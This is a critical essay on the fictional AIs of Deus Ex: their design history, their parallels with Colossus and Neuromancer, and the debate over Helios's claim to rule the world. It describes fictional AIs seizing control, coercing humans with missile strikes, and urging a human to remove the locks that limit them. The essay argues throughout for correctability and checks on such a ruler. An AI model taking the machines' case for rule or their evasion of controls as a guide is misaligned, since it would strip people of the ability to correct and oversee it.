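The early designs had no fusion, only a single machine, which was the villain. The Cutting Room Floor's *Prerelease:Deus Ex* reproduces the premise of *Shooter: Majestic Revelations*, the version Spector's team was planning in 1997. Beneath the layers of conspiracy, the player would discover "a mysterious, soulless machine" that offered an end to war, poverty, hunger and disease "at a terrible price". It would see and know everything the player did, and it would command an army of augmented humans. The premise raises the question of whether it is better to live free in a chaotic world or safely in one that somebody else has designed, but the answer is built in, since only the player can see the price and must stop the machine.

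According to the Deus Ex Wiki, the machine's name was Adam. Spector's 1997 proposal gives that name to its human villain, so either the team later made him a computer or the proposal left out that he was one to keep it a surprise. The AI Adam was not purely an enemy. In one part of the plan he sends Paul a cryptic code, much as Daedalus later contacts JC. The player would finally confront him on the space station that housed his computer, which was named Helios before any AI had that name.

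The team hoped to finish this version by 1998 and set its whole third act on the station, according to Game Developer, a trade site that republished the design document. The developers dropped the station because it was too similar to *System Shock*, a 1994 game in which a hostile AI controls one. They moved the finale to a base on the Moon, where the player would face Ada, whom the *Deus Ex Bible* describes as "an AI that wanted to become a 'benevolent' world dictator". Then they cut the Moon because a level with low gravity and no oxygen would have played too differently from the rest of the game. They reused the Moon base's level designs for Area 51.

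A later design document shows that the name "Daedalus" replaced "Ada". It describes the NSF as "Daedelusmantly opposed to martial law", evidently because someone used a word processor to replace every "Ada" with "Daedelus", which also changed "adamantly". The wiki's editors observe that replacing "Adam" would have produced "Daedelusantly", so the original name must have been "Ada".

In *Majestic Revelations*, Mount Weather was a bunker where the American government had retreated under martial law. Majestic 12 planned to kill the president and his cabinet by sabotaging the oxygen supply. JC was to save them, and the bunker would then become his base. Later drafts made it Daedalus's birthplace and the source of the data for a cure. The developers built the mission to a playable state before cutting it, according to the Deus Ex Wiki, and by December 1999 it was gone from the mission list.

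The design document from that period, about six months before the game's release, moves the handover of the cure to Vandenberg, where Daedalus supplies the data shortly before it merges with Icarus. If the developers had kept this version, Daedalus would have completed a humane task just before it ceased to exist as a separate being, and players might have felt its loss more. They also cut the cure data. In the finished game, Savage's scientists work on a cure, and Daedalus arrives at Vandenberg only to fight.

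The largest change in this history was from Ada to Helios. The team split a single villain's qualities between a helper, Daedalus, and a pursuer, Icarus, then recombined them in Helios, whom the player may join. The team kept the offer to end human misery throughout but dropped the instruction to stop the machine.

### Colossus and Guardian, Wintermute and Neuromancer

Science fiction already had at least two well-known pairs of AIs that merge. One pair appears in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the 1970 film that Spector named among his models in 1997. The United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus, which soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The machines demand a link. They start by exchanging simple arithmetic, move on to mathematics nobody has seen before, and settle on a language their makers can't read. When the two governments cut the connection,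 each machine launches a missile, and the governments hurry to restore it. Colossus and Guardian then act as a single system that rules the world.

In both the film and *Deus Ex*, opposing sides each have a machine, people connect the machines, and what emerges serves neither side. The 1997 premise of *Majestic Revelations* is even closer to the film. At the end of the film, Colossus announces that it has ended war and will solve famine, overpopulation and disease under its absolute authority, and the "soulless machine" of *Majestic Revelations* makes nearly the same offer. But when Spector cited the film as a model for the game's plot, the game didn't yet have two AIs. His remark shows that the film influenced the project, and that it probably influenced the fusion too, though it doesn't prove the latter.

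Colossus and Guardian have separate makers and ask to be linked. When they lose the link, they kill people to get it back. Daedalus and Icarus, by contrast, are versions of one system, and Everett brings them together so that one can destroy the other. None of the dialogue quoted from the game shows either Daedalus or Icarus wanting to merge.

The other pair is in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). A wealthy family, Tessier-Ashpool, owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, and the law limits how far either can grow. Wintermute hires a hacker named Case and several accomplices to break the locks that keep the two apart. Neuromancer doesn't want to merge, so it traps Case's mind on a simulated beach with a copy of his dead girlfriend, hoping he will stay. The operation succeeds, and the combined AI becomes one with the whole network, but it shows little interest in governing anyone.

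Daedalus is arguably more like Wintermute than Neuromancer, the AI the wiki compares it to. Wintermute works through human agents whom it contacts from a distance, as Daedalus does with Jock and the Denton brothers. The wiki likens Daedalus to Neuromancer because each has an opposite, is reluctant to merge with it, and befriends the hero, but only the first of these points holds up well. The dialogue the wiki quotes does not show that Daedalus is reluctant, and Neuromancer imprisons Case, which weakens the claim that it befriends him.

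Some of Gibson's vocabulary reached the game. Its hackers worry about "ice", software that defends a network against intruders, and the annotator of *Deus Ex* traces the word to *Neuromancer*. In Rock Paper Shotgun's oral history of the earlier game *System Shock*, Grossman, one of the writers of *Deus Ex*, calls himself a huge fan of Gibson, and Spector recalls that his first game of *Dungeons & Dragons* was run by the cyberpunk novelist Bruce Sterling. Both men knew this kind of fiction well, but they were talking about *System Shock*, and neither remark concerns the AIs of *Deus Ex*. Without a developer's statement about the fusion, the parallel with Gibson's two AIs is best treated as a resemblance.

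## The arguments for and against rule by a machine

Daedalus fought the people who owned it but never claimed a right to govern anyone. Helios claims that right when JC first meets it, in Area 51. By then JC may have heard two related arguments. A bartender in Hong Kong defends strong government, and Morpheus, the AI in Everett's house, predicts that people will worship whatever watches them. Both conversations are optional, but they raise most of the questions that Helios later tries to answer.

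### A bartender on the separation of powers

The bartender regards China as the last sovereign country in the world. He admits that its government is authoritarian but says it lets people own property, make a profit and get on with their lives, which he considers real freedom. JC adds that this holds only as long as they don't break the law. The bartender says the West was so afraid of strong government that it now has no government, only financial power.

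JC replies that Western governments have limited power by design. The bartender calls this rhetoric from think tanks funded by big businesses. JC says a think tank is hardly as sinister as a dictator like China's premier. The bartender answers that think tanks produce propaganda, and gives the example of the Trilateral Commission, a real policy forum that features in many conspiracy theories.

JC then makes his best point, which is that the strength of the separation of powers, which divides government among bodies that can block one another, is that it acknowledges the petty ambitions of individuals. The bartender objects that a system organised around people's weakest qualities will produce those qualities in its leaders. JC suggests that some of them may be inseparable from human nature. The bartender replies that educated people and civilisations both suppress such qualities in favour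 of better ones.

The bartender's objection has some merit. An official who knows that others will block him if he goes too far may push as hard as he can and rely on them to restrain him. But the bartender criticises the safeguards as if they were the whole design. The American version of the system, which JC presumably has in mind, never assumed that people were merely selfish. According to *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American separation of powers, the founders took from the French philosopher Montesquieu the view that human nature is a mixture of good and bad. They also adopted representative government so that people with knowledge and understanding would make the decisions.

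He also has no remedy for a ruler who fails to suppress his worst qualities. Somebody would have to notice the failure and have the power to correct it, which brings back the separation of powers.

The plot partly supports each man. Majestic 12 secretly directs UNATCO and FEMA, which are public bodies, so the bartender is right that private power can take over a government of limited powers. But the strong government he favors has done no better, since VersaLife makes the Gray Death in Hong Kong.

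### Morpheus on surveillance and God

Everett uses Morpheus, the prototype for Daedalus, to entertain his guests. According to the Deus Ex Wiki, it tells them about themselves or any subject they choose, and it has a holographic face because visitors are more at ease when they can feel some empathy with it. The official strategy guide, quoted on the wiki, says Morpheus is "a bit obsessive" about personal data and collects it through one-way portals. These let it learn about the world without being able to act on it.

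Morpheus greets JC with a summary of his file, which lists no residence, no ancestors and no employer. JC asks what else it knows about him, and it answers, "Everything that can be known." It tells him he is a planned organism, which doesn't shock JC because he and Paul suspected as much while growing up. But he says he sees nothing amusing about spying on people. Morpheus replies that people enjoy being watched, and that it has recorded their smiles as it told them who they were. JC answers that some people don't understand the dangers of indiscriminate surveillance.

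Morpheus then gives a more general account of why people smile. Its remarks come in fragments, but they amount to an argument with five steps:

1. People want others to observe, understand and judge them. Without that desire, groups could not hold together and there would be no civilisation.
2. Gods used to satisfy this desire. They were "apparitions of observation, judgment and punishment", and whatever else people felt about them was secondary.
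3. Fame came next, which Morpheus defines as the observation and judgment of others.
4. Data-mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of data, can now do what God did, because self-aware systems can observe and judge everyone everywhere.
5. People always worship, so they will worship these systems, which they are building themselves.

JC objects that electronic surveillance may inspire fear and obedience, but hardly reverence, and that nobody will ever worship a piece of software that peers at them through a camera. He also says that Morpheus underestimates humankind's love of freedom.

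The first objection is the best, because it challenges the claim that a machine can do what God did. Morpheus responds to it by calling reverence secondary, which makes the argument much easier to win. If God only observed, judged and punished, then a surveillance system with a police force is a fair replacement. But believers generally expect more, including comfort and forgiveness. The wiki lists a "longing for absolution" among the human traits that Morpheus has noticed. A program that has stored every message a person ever sent could easily accuse him, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for the program to forgive him.

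The evidence for the first step is also weak. Morpheus has watched people smile, but they were guests at a rich man's house who had come to be amused, and some may have smiled because they were nervous. Its point about civilisation is more plausible. People behave better when they care what others think of them, and a group whose members didn't care would probably fall apart. But the members of a group judge each other, whereas nobody in Morpheus's future judges the machine. A villager who gossips about his neighbours knows that they gossip about him, and this keeps the judging within bounds.

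A note found in Area 51 gives some support to its prediction that people will worship anyway. Page's transgenic creatures are killing the staff there, and one staff member has written, "Page is God," and "He is the God we made." The writer calls him vengeful, says nobody can hide from him or his creatures, and hopes that he will one day forgive the writer and remake him in the Universal Constructor, the machine that produced the monsters. The note ends with praise for the machine and for God.

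This is very close to what Morpheus describes, and it counts against JC's confidence that surveillance and punishment can't inspire reverence. But the writer is alone, terrified and waiting to die, and he still wants forgiveness, which Morpheus left out.

### Does wanting judgment amount to consent?

Morpheus is making a prediction and never says that people ought to live under an all-seeing machine. It comes closest to recommending this when it says that "God was a dream of good government." That remark leaves open whether the machine would govern well, and one that saw everything but governed badly would not fulfill the dream.

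Even if Morpheus is right that everyone wants judgment, that wouldn't amount to consent to rule by a machine. A student who wants an examiner to mark her essay hasn't agreed to let him read her diary or decide where she will live. To consent, a person has to know roughly what the arrangement is and be able to refuse it.

Everett's guests come fairly close to meeting this standard. They presumably didn't agree to the collection of the data, but they know that Morpheus is about to tell them about themselves, they can leave the room, and Morpheus has no power over them afterwards. But the billions of people whose messages pass through Area 51 accept the Aquinas Protocol because it gives them a faster network, and Page doesn't tell them that it also lets him read their mail.

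Anna Navarre, the UNATCO agent who wants machines to search every call and letter, defends surveillance on different grounds, those of safety. In her essay she looks forward to quiet streets, cook-outs with strangers, and nights when people can sleep with their doors and windows wide open. People want these things and could in principle vote for cameras to get them, but Navarre doesn't propose a vote. She writes that every citizen of the world must come under surveillance, and then explains why they will like it.

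One could object that this standard is too strict, because hardly anyone consents to an ordinary government either. People are born under one and obey it, though they can usually object later by voting, protesting, suing or leaving the country. No one could leave the reach of a single system that watches the whole world, so the other ways of objecting would matter more under a machine than under a state.

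### Helios's argument and JC's replies

When Helios announces that it will govern, JC asks why it wants to rule the world and who gave it the directive. He is sure a human being must be behind its ambition. Helios replies that it should regulate human affairs precisely because it lacks all ambition, while human beings are prey to it. It says human history is a series of inane squabbles, each coming closer to total destruction.

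JC answers that the struggle for power can be peaceful and constructive in a society with democratic institutions, and that people just need to put their institutions back in order. Helios replies that people invented the checks and balances of democratic government because they realised how unfit they were to govern themselves. They needed a system, it says, and they came up with an industrial-age machine.

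JC says that human beings may not be perfect, but a computer program with language synthesis is hardly the answer to the world's problems. Helios replies that people without computers had to organize themselves into crude decision-making structures, which were unstable. It calls itself a more advanced solution that involves no organic beings, and says it will carry out its directive to make the world safe and prosperous. It orders JC to go to Sector 4, the deepest part of the base, and deactivate the uplink locks, which keep it from connecting fully to the network. JC says he will think about it.

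Without the history, Helios's argument runs as follows:

1. Checks and balances exist because people recognised that they govern badly.
2. They are a system for making decisions, and a crude one.
3. Helios makes decisions without the ambition that causes human beings to govern badly.
4. A better system for making decisions should replace a worse one.
5. Helios should therefore govern, without human beings.

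### What the admission of weakness supports

James Madison would have accepted the first step. In *Federalist No. 51* (text from the Bill of Rights Institute), an essay he published in 1788 in support of the American constitution, he writes that the need for devices to control abuses of government may be "a reflection on human nature", and that government itself is the greatest such reflection. If men were angels, he says, they would need no government, and if angels governed men, the government would need no controls.

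But Madison concludes that the controls must stay. Since men will govern men, a constitution must give the government enough power over the people and then "oblige it to control itself." The main control is the government's dependence on the people, but mankind has learned from experience that it needs others. Madison also says that ambition must counteract ambition, the same point JC makes to the bartender.

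Human weakness is therefore a reason to check any ruler who might share it. Helios can treat it as a reason to remove the checks only if Helios is one of Madison's angels. Its argument depends on the third step, for which it offers no evidence except its own word.

Human beings also built Helios. Everett designed its ancestor and Page modified the copy, but neither planned exactly what came out. If people are too flawed to govern, it is fair to ask how they could have built a flawless governor. This objection isn't decisive, because people do build machines that outperform them, as when someone who is bad at arithmetic makes a good calculator. But he can check the calculator by working out a few sums on paper, and nobody has a list of correct political answers to compare with Helios's decisions.

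This is why JC's question about the directive was a good one, but Helios only half answers it. Helios denies having ambition and later says it has a directive, but it never says whose directive it is.

### Is a lack of ambition enough?

Helios may not want power for its own sake, but it would still need power to carry out its directive, since nobody can make the whole world safe and prosperous without controlling much of it. *Beyond Choices* (Davtyan, 2024), a bachelor's thesis on the game, summarises Helios's position as the claim that human ambitions have historically led to destructive outcomes. That may well be true, but it makes little difference to the people being ruled whether a ruler takes control because he enjoys it or because his instructions require it.

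Rulers can govern badly without being ambitious, because they also make mistakes, act on false reports and pursue aims that turn out to be foolish. The military robot that mistook three people in Paris for terrorists made an error of this kind. Checks help with such errors as well as with greed, since a second body that has to approve a decision may notice what the first one missed.

The second step has a similar gap. Helios treats checks and balances as a primitive computer that takes in problems and puts out decisions, and by that standard a faster computer would be an improvement. But Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Checks and Balances* reserves the term for free governments and defines it as an equilibrium between different powers whose functions the constitution limits. An equilibrium needs at least two parties, so although Helios could be a more advanced ministry or parliamentary committee,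 it can't be a more advanced version of checks and balances if it is the only power left.

*The Classic Concept* offers another reason to keep several powers. It calls the American arrangement an "architecture for learning" because that arrangement takes an open-ended approach to the tasks of government. On this view, people don't know in advance everything they want from a government, and they find out partly by arguing. Helios has already settled on safety and prosperity. Both are reasonable goals, but they often conflict, and people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Navarre, for example, would give up every private conversation in the world for safety, but the members of Silhouette plainly would not.

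JC comes near this point when he says that democratic competition can be constructive, but he doesn't develop it. *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, an anonymous essay that compares Helios with a murderous computer in a story by Harlan Ellison, attributes to him the stronger claim that democracy has value precisely because of the struggle. JC says only that the struggle for power can be peaceful and constructive where the institutions work.

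His last reply is weaker still. Helios is more than a program that can talk, and calling it one doesn't show that it would govern badly. He also doesn't say how anyone could repair the institutions while Majestic 12 runs FEMA, UNATCO and the network. The best argument for Helios is probably that Madison's republic no longer exists in the game's world, and an unchecked machine that wants people to be safe might be preferable to an unchecked Bob Page. But this doesn't show that Helios would be better than working institutions, and the player never gets to compare the two because none of the three endings carries out JC's proposal.

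### What would make an all-seeing ruler correctable

If Helios can't show in advance that it will govern well, people need a way to correct it when it governs badly. JC never asks for one, but the game contains most of what he would need to work out its terms.

People would first have to find out that something had gone wrong and be able to tell each other about it, which is difficult when the ruler controls their communications. Helios can probably use the backdoor in Aquinas to rewrite messages, since it runs on Page's equipment. If so, a farmer who writes to complain that the machine has ruined his harvest can't be sure his complaint will arrive as he wrote it, and a newspaper can't trust its count of such complaints. Votes sent over the network could be altered too. People could correct such a ruler only if they had some means of communication that it couldn't alter, and preferably couldn't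 read. Everett's chip of single-use codes, which he made to arrange secret meetings, shows that this is still possible in the 2050s, at least for two people who know each other.

They would also need to judge the results for themselves, including by counting deaths independently of Helios. If Helios both pursues safety and measures it, it can report success whatever happens.

Finally, somebody would have to be able to overrule the machine without its permission, and the uplink locks give JC this power for a while. GameBanshee's walkthrough, *Merge with Helios AI Ending*, describes how he removes them. He finds the door code for an Aquinas substation on a datapad beside a corpse, gets past an electrical discharge that can kill him, and uses a security terminal to open the way to the routers. He then presses two buttons at opposite ends of the router room to open up a computer, which he uses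 to engage the primary router. Helios tells him the logins for the terminal and the computer, but it can't press the buttons itself.

So Helios is subject to a physical limit, and it first wants JC to remove that limit. He could reasonably have countered by offering, for example, to let Helios run vaccine distribution for a year while the locks stayed in place and people outside Area 51 examined the results. The dialogue doesn't give the player this option.

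Another possibility is to have more than one machine. Until they fused, Daedalus and Icarus each limited what the other could do, much as Madison wanted one ambition to limit another. This was not a constitutional system, since each was trying to destroy the other and neither answered to the public. But it shows that government by machines need not mean government by a single machine, the only kind Helios considers.

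The drawback of making a machine ruler correctable is that bad people can use the controls too. If a switch could stop Helios, Page would be the first to try to use it. That risk is a reason to divide control of the switch among several people who don't trust one another, rather than to do without a switch.

### How the staging pulls both ways

Players also judge Helios by its behaviour, which counts both for and against it. In its favour, it turns against Page, who expects to merge with it and become a god. According to Davtyan, Helios at first seems to have sided with Page but has actually chosen JC. Davtyan infers that it chose JC because of a plan for a utopian society that it inherited from Daedalus. His account of Daedalus's plan to preserve human life and culture comes from a 1999 design document, and in the first debate Helios speaks only of its directive.

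Helios also lets JC walk away. *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes* puts a lot of weight on this, and argues that Helios waits because it has understood that it can't want the right things without a human being. A simpler explanation is that Helios needs somebody to press the buttons. It could hardly punish JC for hesitating and then expect him to help. Both explanations may be true, but as long as Helios can't get what it wants without JC, its waiting is poor evidence that it respects his choice.

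Helios gives better evidence later, when it proposes the merger and admits that it needs JC to understand people and govern them well. This reverses its earlier boast that it improved on democracy because it had no organic beings in it. The essayist treats the change as a move from cold directives to something like vulnerability. It might also be a change of tactics, since JC had rejected the first offer. Helios doesn't explain why it changed its mind, so the player has to decide whether to believe it.

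The case against Helios begins with its manner. It tells JC what he will do and adds "yes", as though he had already agreed. It has the world's communications at its disposal before anyone has accepted it as a ruler. A TV Tropes contributor says that by the time JC reaches Area 51, Helios has already taken over Hong Kong and gone after the triads, the city's criminal societies. The contributor suggests that this may be why Tong, who lives there, suddenly wants to bring down the whole network. If this reading is right, Helios started to rule before it asked for anyone's help, so its invitation to JC is less of a concession than it looks.

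To reach the routers, JC logs in as "page" with the password "uberalles", from the German for "above all", which many people associate with the Nazis. To engage the primary router, he logs in as "icarus" with the password "panopticon". The panopticon was a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. An inspector in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners couldn't tell when he was looking, so they had to behave as if he always were. Foucault later used it as a model of how modern institutions control people, so the password may be one of Pacotti's allusions to him.

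The password "panopticon" belongs to Icarus's account, so Page or his staff may have chosen it before Helios existed, and it may not reveal how Helios sees its own rule. An unsigned order in *Deus Ex*, presumably from Page, gives the other password to a sergeant and tells him to let nobody touch the routers. Helios may just be passing on what it found in the files. We can learn more about the writers from the passwords, because they made the player type the name of a type of prison to give the world a ruler.

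Davtyan calls the ruler that results from the merger a "benevolent dictator" who combines Helios's logic with JC's morality and judgment. Whether the ruler would be benevolent depends on what Helios and JC intend, and the cues about that are mixed. It is much less doubtful that the ruler would be a dictator, since Helios asks for power over everyone and proposes no way for anyone to take it back.

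## The three endings and who holds power in each

When JC reaches Area 51, Bob Page is hours away from joining his mind to Helios. In *Deus Ex*, the annotated edition of the game's texts, an engineer reports that the link is ready and expects the last tests to take another five or six hours. The engineer isn't sure the merger is a good idea but leaves that to the doctors. A colleague tracing a leak in the reactor room has heard only that Page is worried about the power grid because of "some sort of medical procedure this afternoon".

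In a line listed by The Cutting Room Floor, Page tells JC, "You were just a prototype, Denton, a prototype for me." Both men have nanotechnological implants, so Page probably means that Majestic 12 used JC to test the technology Page now needs. Helios, however, prefers JC to Page.

Everett, Tong and Helios all want JC to stop Page. As JC descends through the base, each asks him to do something different to the machinery in Sector 4, where Page waits in a tank.

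### Merging with Helios

Helios has already argued with JC about its right to govern, and its final offer is much shorter. PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision*, a debate among the magazine's writers about the endings, quotes the offer. Helios tells JC that he is ready and that it doesn't want to wait for Page. "With human understanding and network access, we can administrate the world, yes, yes," it says. It has already begun in Hong Kong, where it has ordered the police to take down their roadblocks.

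The player removes the uplink locks at the Aquinas routers, then walks back to Sector 3, takes a lift to the third level of the Aquinas Hub and goes out on a catwalk to Helios. GameBanshee rates this the easiest of the three endings.

JC asks what will happen to him, and Helios answers, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices." *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, an essay comparing Helios with a murderous computer, quotes this reply and Helios's description of its existence so far: "Pure. Disconnected. Alone. Stagnant." JC agrees to merge, and the two become a single ruler of the world who controls every connected machine and hears everything said over the network.

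The scene closes with Voltaire's remark that if there were no God, it would be necessary to invent him. The essayist, who dates the line to 1768, thinks it describes a god that a human being has chosen to become part of. The line suits Helios less well in its original context, a poem in which Voltaire goes on to warn kings that if they oppress him, he has an avenger in heaven. He wanted a god whom rulers would fear, but after the merger the god is the ruler, with nobody above it to fear.

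### Tong's dark age

Tong plans to take down the global network by destroying the hub that all its traffic passes through. He tells JC that the United Nations made Area 51 the hub for electronic communications decades ago, and that the Aquinas Protocol now lets Page censor every form of media.

JC thinks this sounds like overkill. Tong replies that as long as technology spans the globe, someone will hold the world in his hand. If it isn't Page, it will be Everett or Stanton Dowd, another Illuminati leader. JC objects that another Stone Age would hardly be an improvement. Tong says he has something milder in mind, an age of city-states and craftsmen, with "government on a scale comprehensible to its citizens".

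To bring this about, the player cuts off the coolant to the base's antimatter reactors, disables the failsafes and activates the reactors so that they melt down. The staff don't seem to understand the equipment well. One maintenance worker calls the base an undocumented mess of 1950s technology and new toys from the labs. Another writes that the secondary cooling readings look wrong, but admits that he is "just guessing at what right is".

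The explosions destroy Area 51, Page and Helios, and the network goes down. The Deus Ex Wiki prints Tong's last message, including two lines that the developers recorded but cut. As the signal fails, he says that people will start again and live in villages. He also tells JC to "find us" if he survives.

In the epigraph, the Lebanese-American writer Kahlil Gibran says that people once obeyed kings and emperors but "today we kneel only to truth". This fits Tong's hopes better than his methods. Page could falsify the news because he controlled the network, but villagers with no network would struggle to learn what had happened beyond the next valley, even if nobody was lying to them.

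### Everett's invisible hand

Everett appears as a hologram and asks JC to kill Page but spare everything else, including the power station and Helios. "They can be made to serve us," he says. He and JC would rule in secret, "with an invisible hand", as the Illuminati have always done. JC asks whether they shouldn't end the tyranny for everyone. Everett replies that "there's such a thing as a compassionate conspiracy" and that they won't need Page's commandos or crude inventions.

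He also has a blunter speech for players who miss this conversation. According to The Cutting Room Floor, he warns JC not to trust Tong and says they should "kill Bob Page but preserve the power apparatus". He says the two of them can then rebuild the planet however they like.

Page draws his power from four blue fusion devices. He had his engineers connect them in a redundant array, so JC has to shut down all four. JC then triggers the Infusion Control Switch, which kills Page. In the closing scene, JC and Everett discuss their plans for a world that the Illuminati now rule unopposed. The Deus Ex Wiki concludes that JC is at least complicit in these plans.

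The epigraph, from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, is "Better to reign in hell, than serve in heaven." In the poem, Satan says this after God has thrown him out of heaven, so it is a weak endorsement of Everett's ending. It also works as a comment on Helios, because a world run by the machine might be safer and richer than Everett's, but JC's fellow humans would be its subjects.

### Who decides and who agreed

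PC Gamer's summary of the case for the Illuminati begins with the claim that people don't understand how government operates, so democracy gives power to the most superficially appealing demagogue. Tong has nearly the same complaint, but he would shrink government until its citizens can understand it. Everett would leave it to the few who already do, while Helios can understand all of it at once.

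The table compares the endings as they stand when the closing scenes finish, leaving aside the sequel, which treats all three as having happened.

| | Merger with Helios | Tong's dark age | Everett's Illuminati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides afterwards | JC and Helios, as one being | Whoever governs each town or village | Everett, Dowd and JC, in secret |
| Who consented | JC and Helios | JC and Tong | JC, Everett and Dowd |
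| Who can correct a mistake | Only the ruler | Local people, if the mistake is local | Other members of the Illuminati |
| What the transition costs | Everyone's privacy | The lives of people at the base and of an unknown number who depend on the network | Page's life, and the chance of open government |
| Can anyone undo it? | Probably only with the ruler's consent | Yes, by rebuilding the network over many years, but the dead stay dead | Yes, because the network survives, but only insiders know there is anything to undo |

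None of the three plans includes asking the public. Tong has the best excuse, since the survivors of his plan could go on to govern themselves, but those who die because of it, such as patients whose hospitals can't order medicine, would never have agreed to it.

Page is about to merge with Helios, and nobody can hold a referendum in five hours. That emergency gives JC a good reason to stop Page at once, by force if necessary, but it doesn't justify deciding how the world will be governed for the next century. Of the three plans, only Everett's stops Page without also doing something very hard to reverse.

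### Would JC's conscience restrain Helios?

Tom Francis, the PC Gamer writer who chose Helios, reasoned that a dictator can go wrong only through stupidity or evil. He considered Helios not stupid and himself not evil. He was fairly sure its knowledge would survive the merger, but he still had to consider whether Helios was evil and might overpower him. He decided that Helios is sentient enough to want something but doesn't know what, so it needs a human to work out what is good and bad. He would rather do that himself than leave it to Everett or Page.

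*The Same Wound, Two Outcomes* likewise argues that Helios has enormous reach but no reason to prefer one outcome to another until it takes in values from outside. JC showed that he has such values in the first debate, when he argued back although he could have complied. After the merger, he is the part of the new being that makes it want the right things, rather than a puppet or a user interface. The essay still calls the ending a near miss, because Helios was already issuing orders and treating human choice as a problem before JC joined it.

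This is the best argument for the merger, especially since the merged being could, in its first week, read Majestic 12's files on the Gray Death, find out where people were falling ill and direct the vaccine there. Neither of the other plans offers anything so useful so quickly.

But Helios has promised very little about JC. If JC's choices determine who he becomes, and he makes every later choice jointly with Helios, the man who argued for democracy may not last long. The essayist concedes that Helios doesn't guarantee JC's memory or personality. Francis also leaves out a third kind of bad dictator, who is clever and means well but wants something his subjects don't.

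Even if JC's conscience survives the merger intact, other people will be less able to reinforce it than they have been until now. *Deus Ex Alternate Conversations Guide* (crazyrabbits, 2015) lists a speech in which Paul tells JC off if he gets on a train and leaves hostages behind in a subway station. Sam Carter, who runs the armoury, has lines that depend on whether JC has been violent. Both men could go on scolding JC after the merger, but he would control the network they used to do it and could ignore them without consequence.

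Helios also makes no effort to find out what sort of conscience it is getting from JC. A doctor in a free clinic responds differently depending on whether JC kills a homeless man there or asks him to leave. But the only variation that crazyrabbits lists for Helios in Area 51 is a plea to reconsider if JC sets out to destroy the base, so Helios appears to make the same offer whether JC has killed people or spared nearly everyone he met. If Helios is looking for a moral guide, it should care about this difference more than anything else about JC.

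JC may also be very young. Records in the cloning laboratory at Area 51 show that Majestic 12 grew him, and the annotator of *Deus Ex* infers from them that he is at least one year old but probably no more than three. On this reading, Majestic 12 accelerated his growth and gave him false memories. An e-mail about sending him to a school in Switzerland suggests a longer childhood, so the annotator reconciles the two accounts by assuming that the acceleration happened in stages. Either way, Page's organisation did much to form the character that is supposed to keep Helios humane.

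None of this shows that the merged ruler would be cruel. A player who has been careful with other people's lives throughout the game has some reason to trust himself, but the billions of people he would rule have never heard of him and so have no reason to trust him.

### Who dies if the network fails

Killing Page leaves the hub that made him so powerful intact, and its next owner could use it as he did. Only Tong's plan deals with this problem directly, by destroying the means of ruling the whole world. John Walker, who chose it for PC Gamer, thought it followed from the game's subject, which he took to be the evils of capitalism and the gulf between rich and poor. In his view, if a conspiracy had used the network to build that world, only destroying the network could restore equality.

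Walker later changed his mind. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?*, he returns to the game after fifteen years and calls the idea that communication is the great evil "utter madness". He writes that to cut the world into isolated pieces is "to damn billions to misery and death".

He doesn't explain how he arrives at billions, and his figure covers misery as well as death, but many people would clearly be in danger. Cities that import their food would have to arrange every delivery by messenger. A hospital that ran out of a drug couldn't find out who still had some. Aircraft in flight would lose contact with the ground if Tong is right that all transmissions will stop, although it is hard to see why two people with ordinary radios would need a hub in Nevada. At roughly today's population of eight billion, the loss of one person in a hundred would mean 80 million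 deaths.

The plague makes the plan even more dangerous. The scientists at Vandenberg are trying to produce a cure, and without a network they would have to announce it by letter and persuade distant towns that it was genuine. The developers meant Tong himself to be ill. The Cutting Room Floor has notes asking for signs of the Gray Death in his voice during the Paris missions, including a hacking cough, but only one line in the finished game follows them. This version of Tong would have known what the disease does when he proposed cutting off the people who had it.

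All three plans are meant to stop Page, so the lives saved by stopping him are not a reason to prefer Tong's, even if Page would have killed more people than a blackout. Tong can fairly claim that his plan makes another Page less likely, but the player has to weigh that against deaths that would begin within days.

PC Gamer expects small wars and poor education from the dark age, but it also supposes that government on such a small scale would be immune to corruption. That seems far too hopeful. A man who owns the only well in a village can rule it without a computer, and Majestic 12's soldiers would still have their guns. The villagers couldn't call for help, though they would at least know who was oppressing them, unlike most people in the game's world.

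### The record of the compassionate conspiracy

Tony Ellis, the PC Gamer writer who sided with Everett, wants human beings rather than a machine to control human destiny. He grants that the Illuminati are flawed and fallible but says this is what being human is about. He thinks it is terminally naive to expect more equality from a dark age. In support, he quotes the actor Orson Welles, who said that Italy under the Borgias had thirty years of bloodshed and produced the Renaissance, while Switzerland had five hundred years of peace and produced the cuckoo clock.

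Welles is an odd choice here, because he speaks those lines in *The Third Man* as Harry Lime, a racketeer who sells diluted penicillin in a city short of medicine. Majestic 12 holds power in *Deus Ex* through much the same trade. The Borgias' victims also had no say in whether Michelangelo's work was worth their suffering.

Ellis could make a better argument, which is that Everett's plan destroys the least and leaves the most options open. Page dies, but the base, the network and Helios survive, and the uplink locks stay in place. Someone could still open the locks later to let Helios govern, or melt down the reactors as Tong wanted. The other two plans are harder to reverse.

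PC Gamer also counts it as an advantage that the Illuminati have no supreme ruler, which suggests that the members might restrain one another. Everett's treatment of Lucius DeBeers, the oldest living member, isn't encouraging. DeBeers is 150, lives in a tank of saline in Everett's house, and believes that Everett is going to revive him. According to crazyrabbits, JC can tell him that Everett has no intention of doing so, and Everett chides JC if he switches off DeBeers's life support. Walker says he refused Everett any power in both of his playthroughs because of this deception.

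Other documents in *Deus Ex* make the conspiracy look even less compassionate. In an e-mail that players can find at Area 51, a Dr Olivaw replies to Everett's request to discuss breeding people for nano-augmentation. Olivaw suggests using data that the Illuminati collected during smallpox vaccinations in the 1940s to pick suitable couples. Scientists could then clone the couples' offspring and have the "parents" (quotation marks in the original) raise the copies under supervision, which would supply "redundancy for further experimental trials".

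A more recent example comes from Majestic 12's undersea laboratory. A man called Ridley infected its computers with a virus that let dangerous animals out of their pens and turned the gun turrets on the staff. He apologised to one staff member by e-mail and told her that her sacrifice would be "for a higher cause". Page blames Illuminati agents for the sabotage. Page is a liar, but Ridley's own message about a plan laid out over a thousand years supports this accusation.

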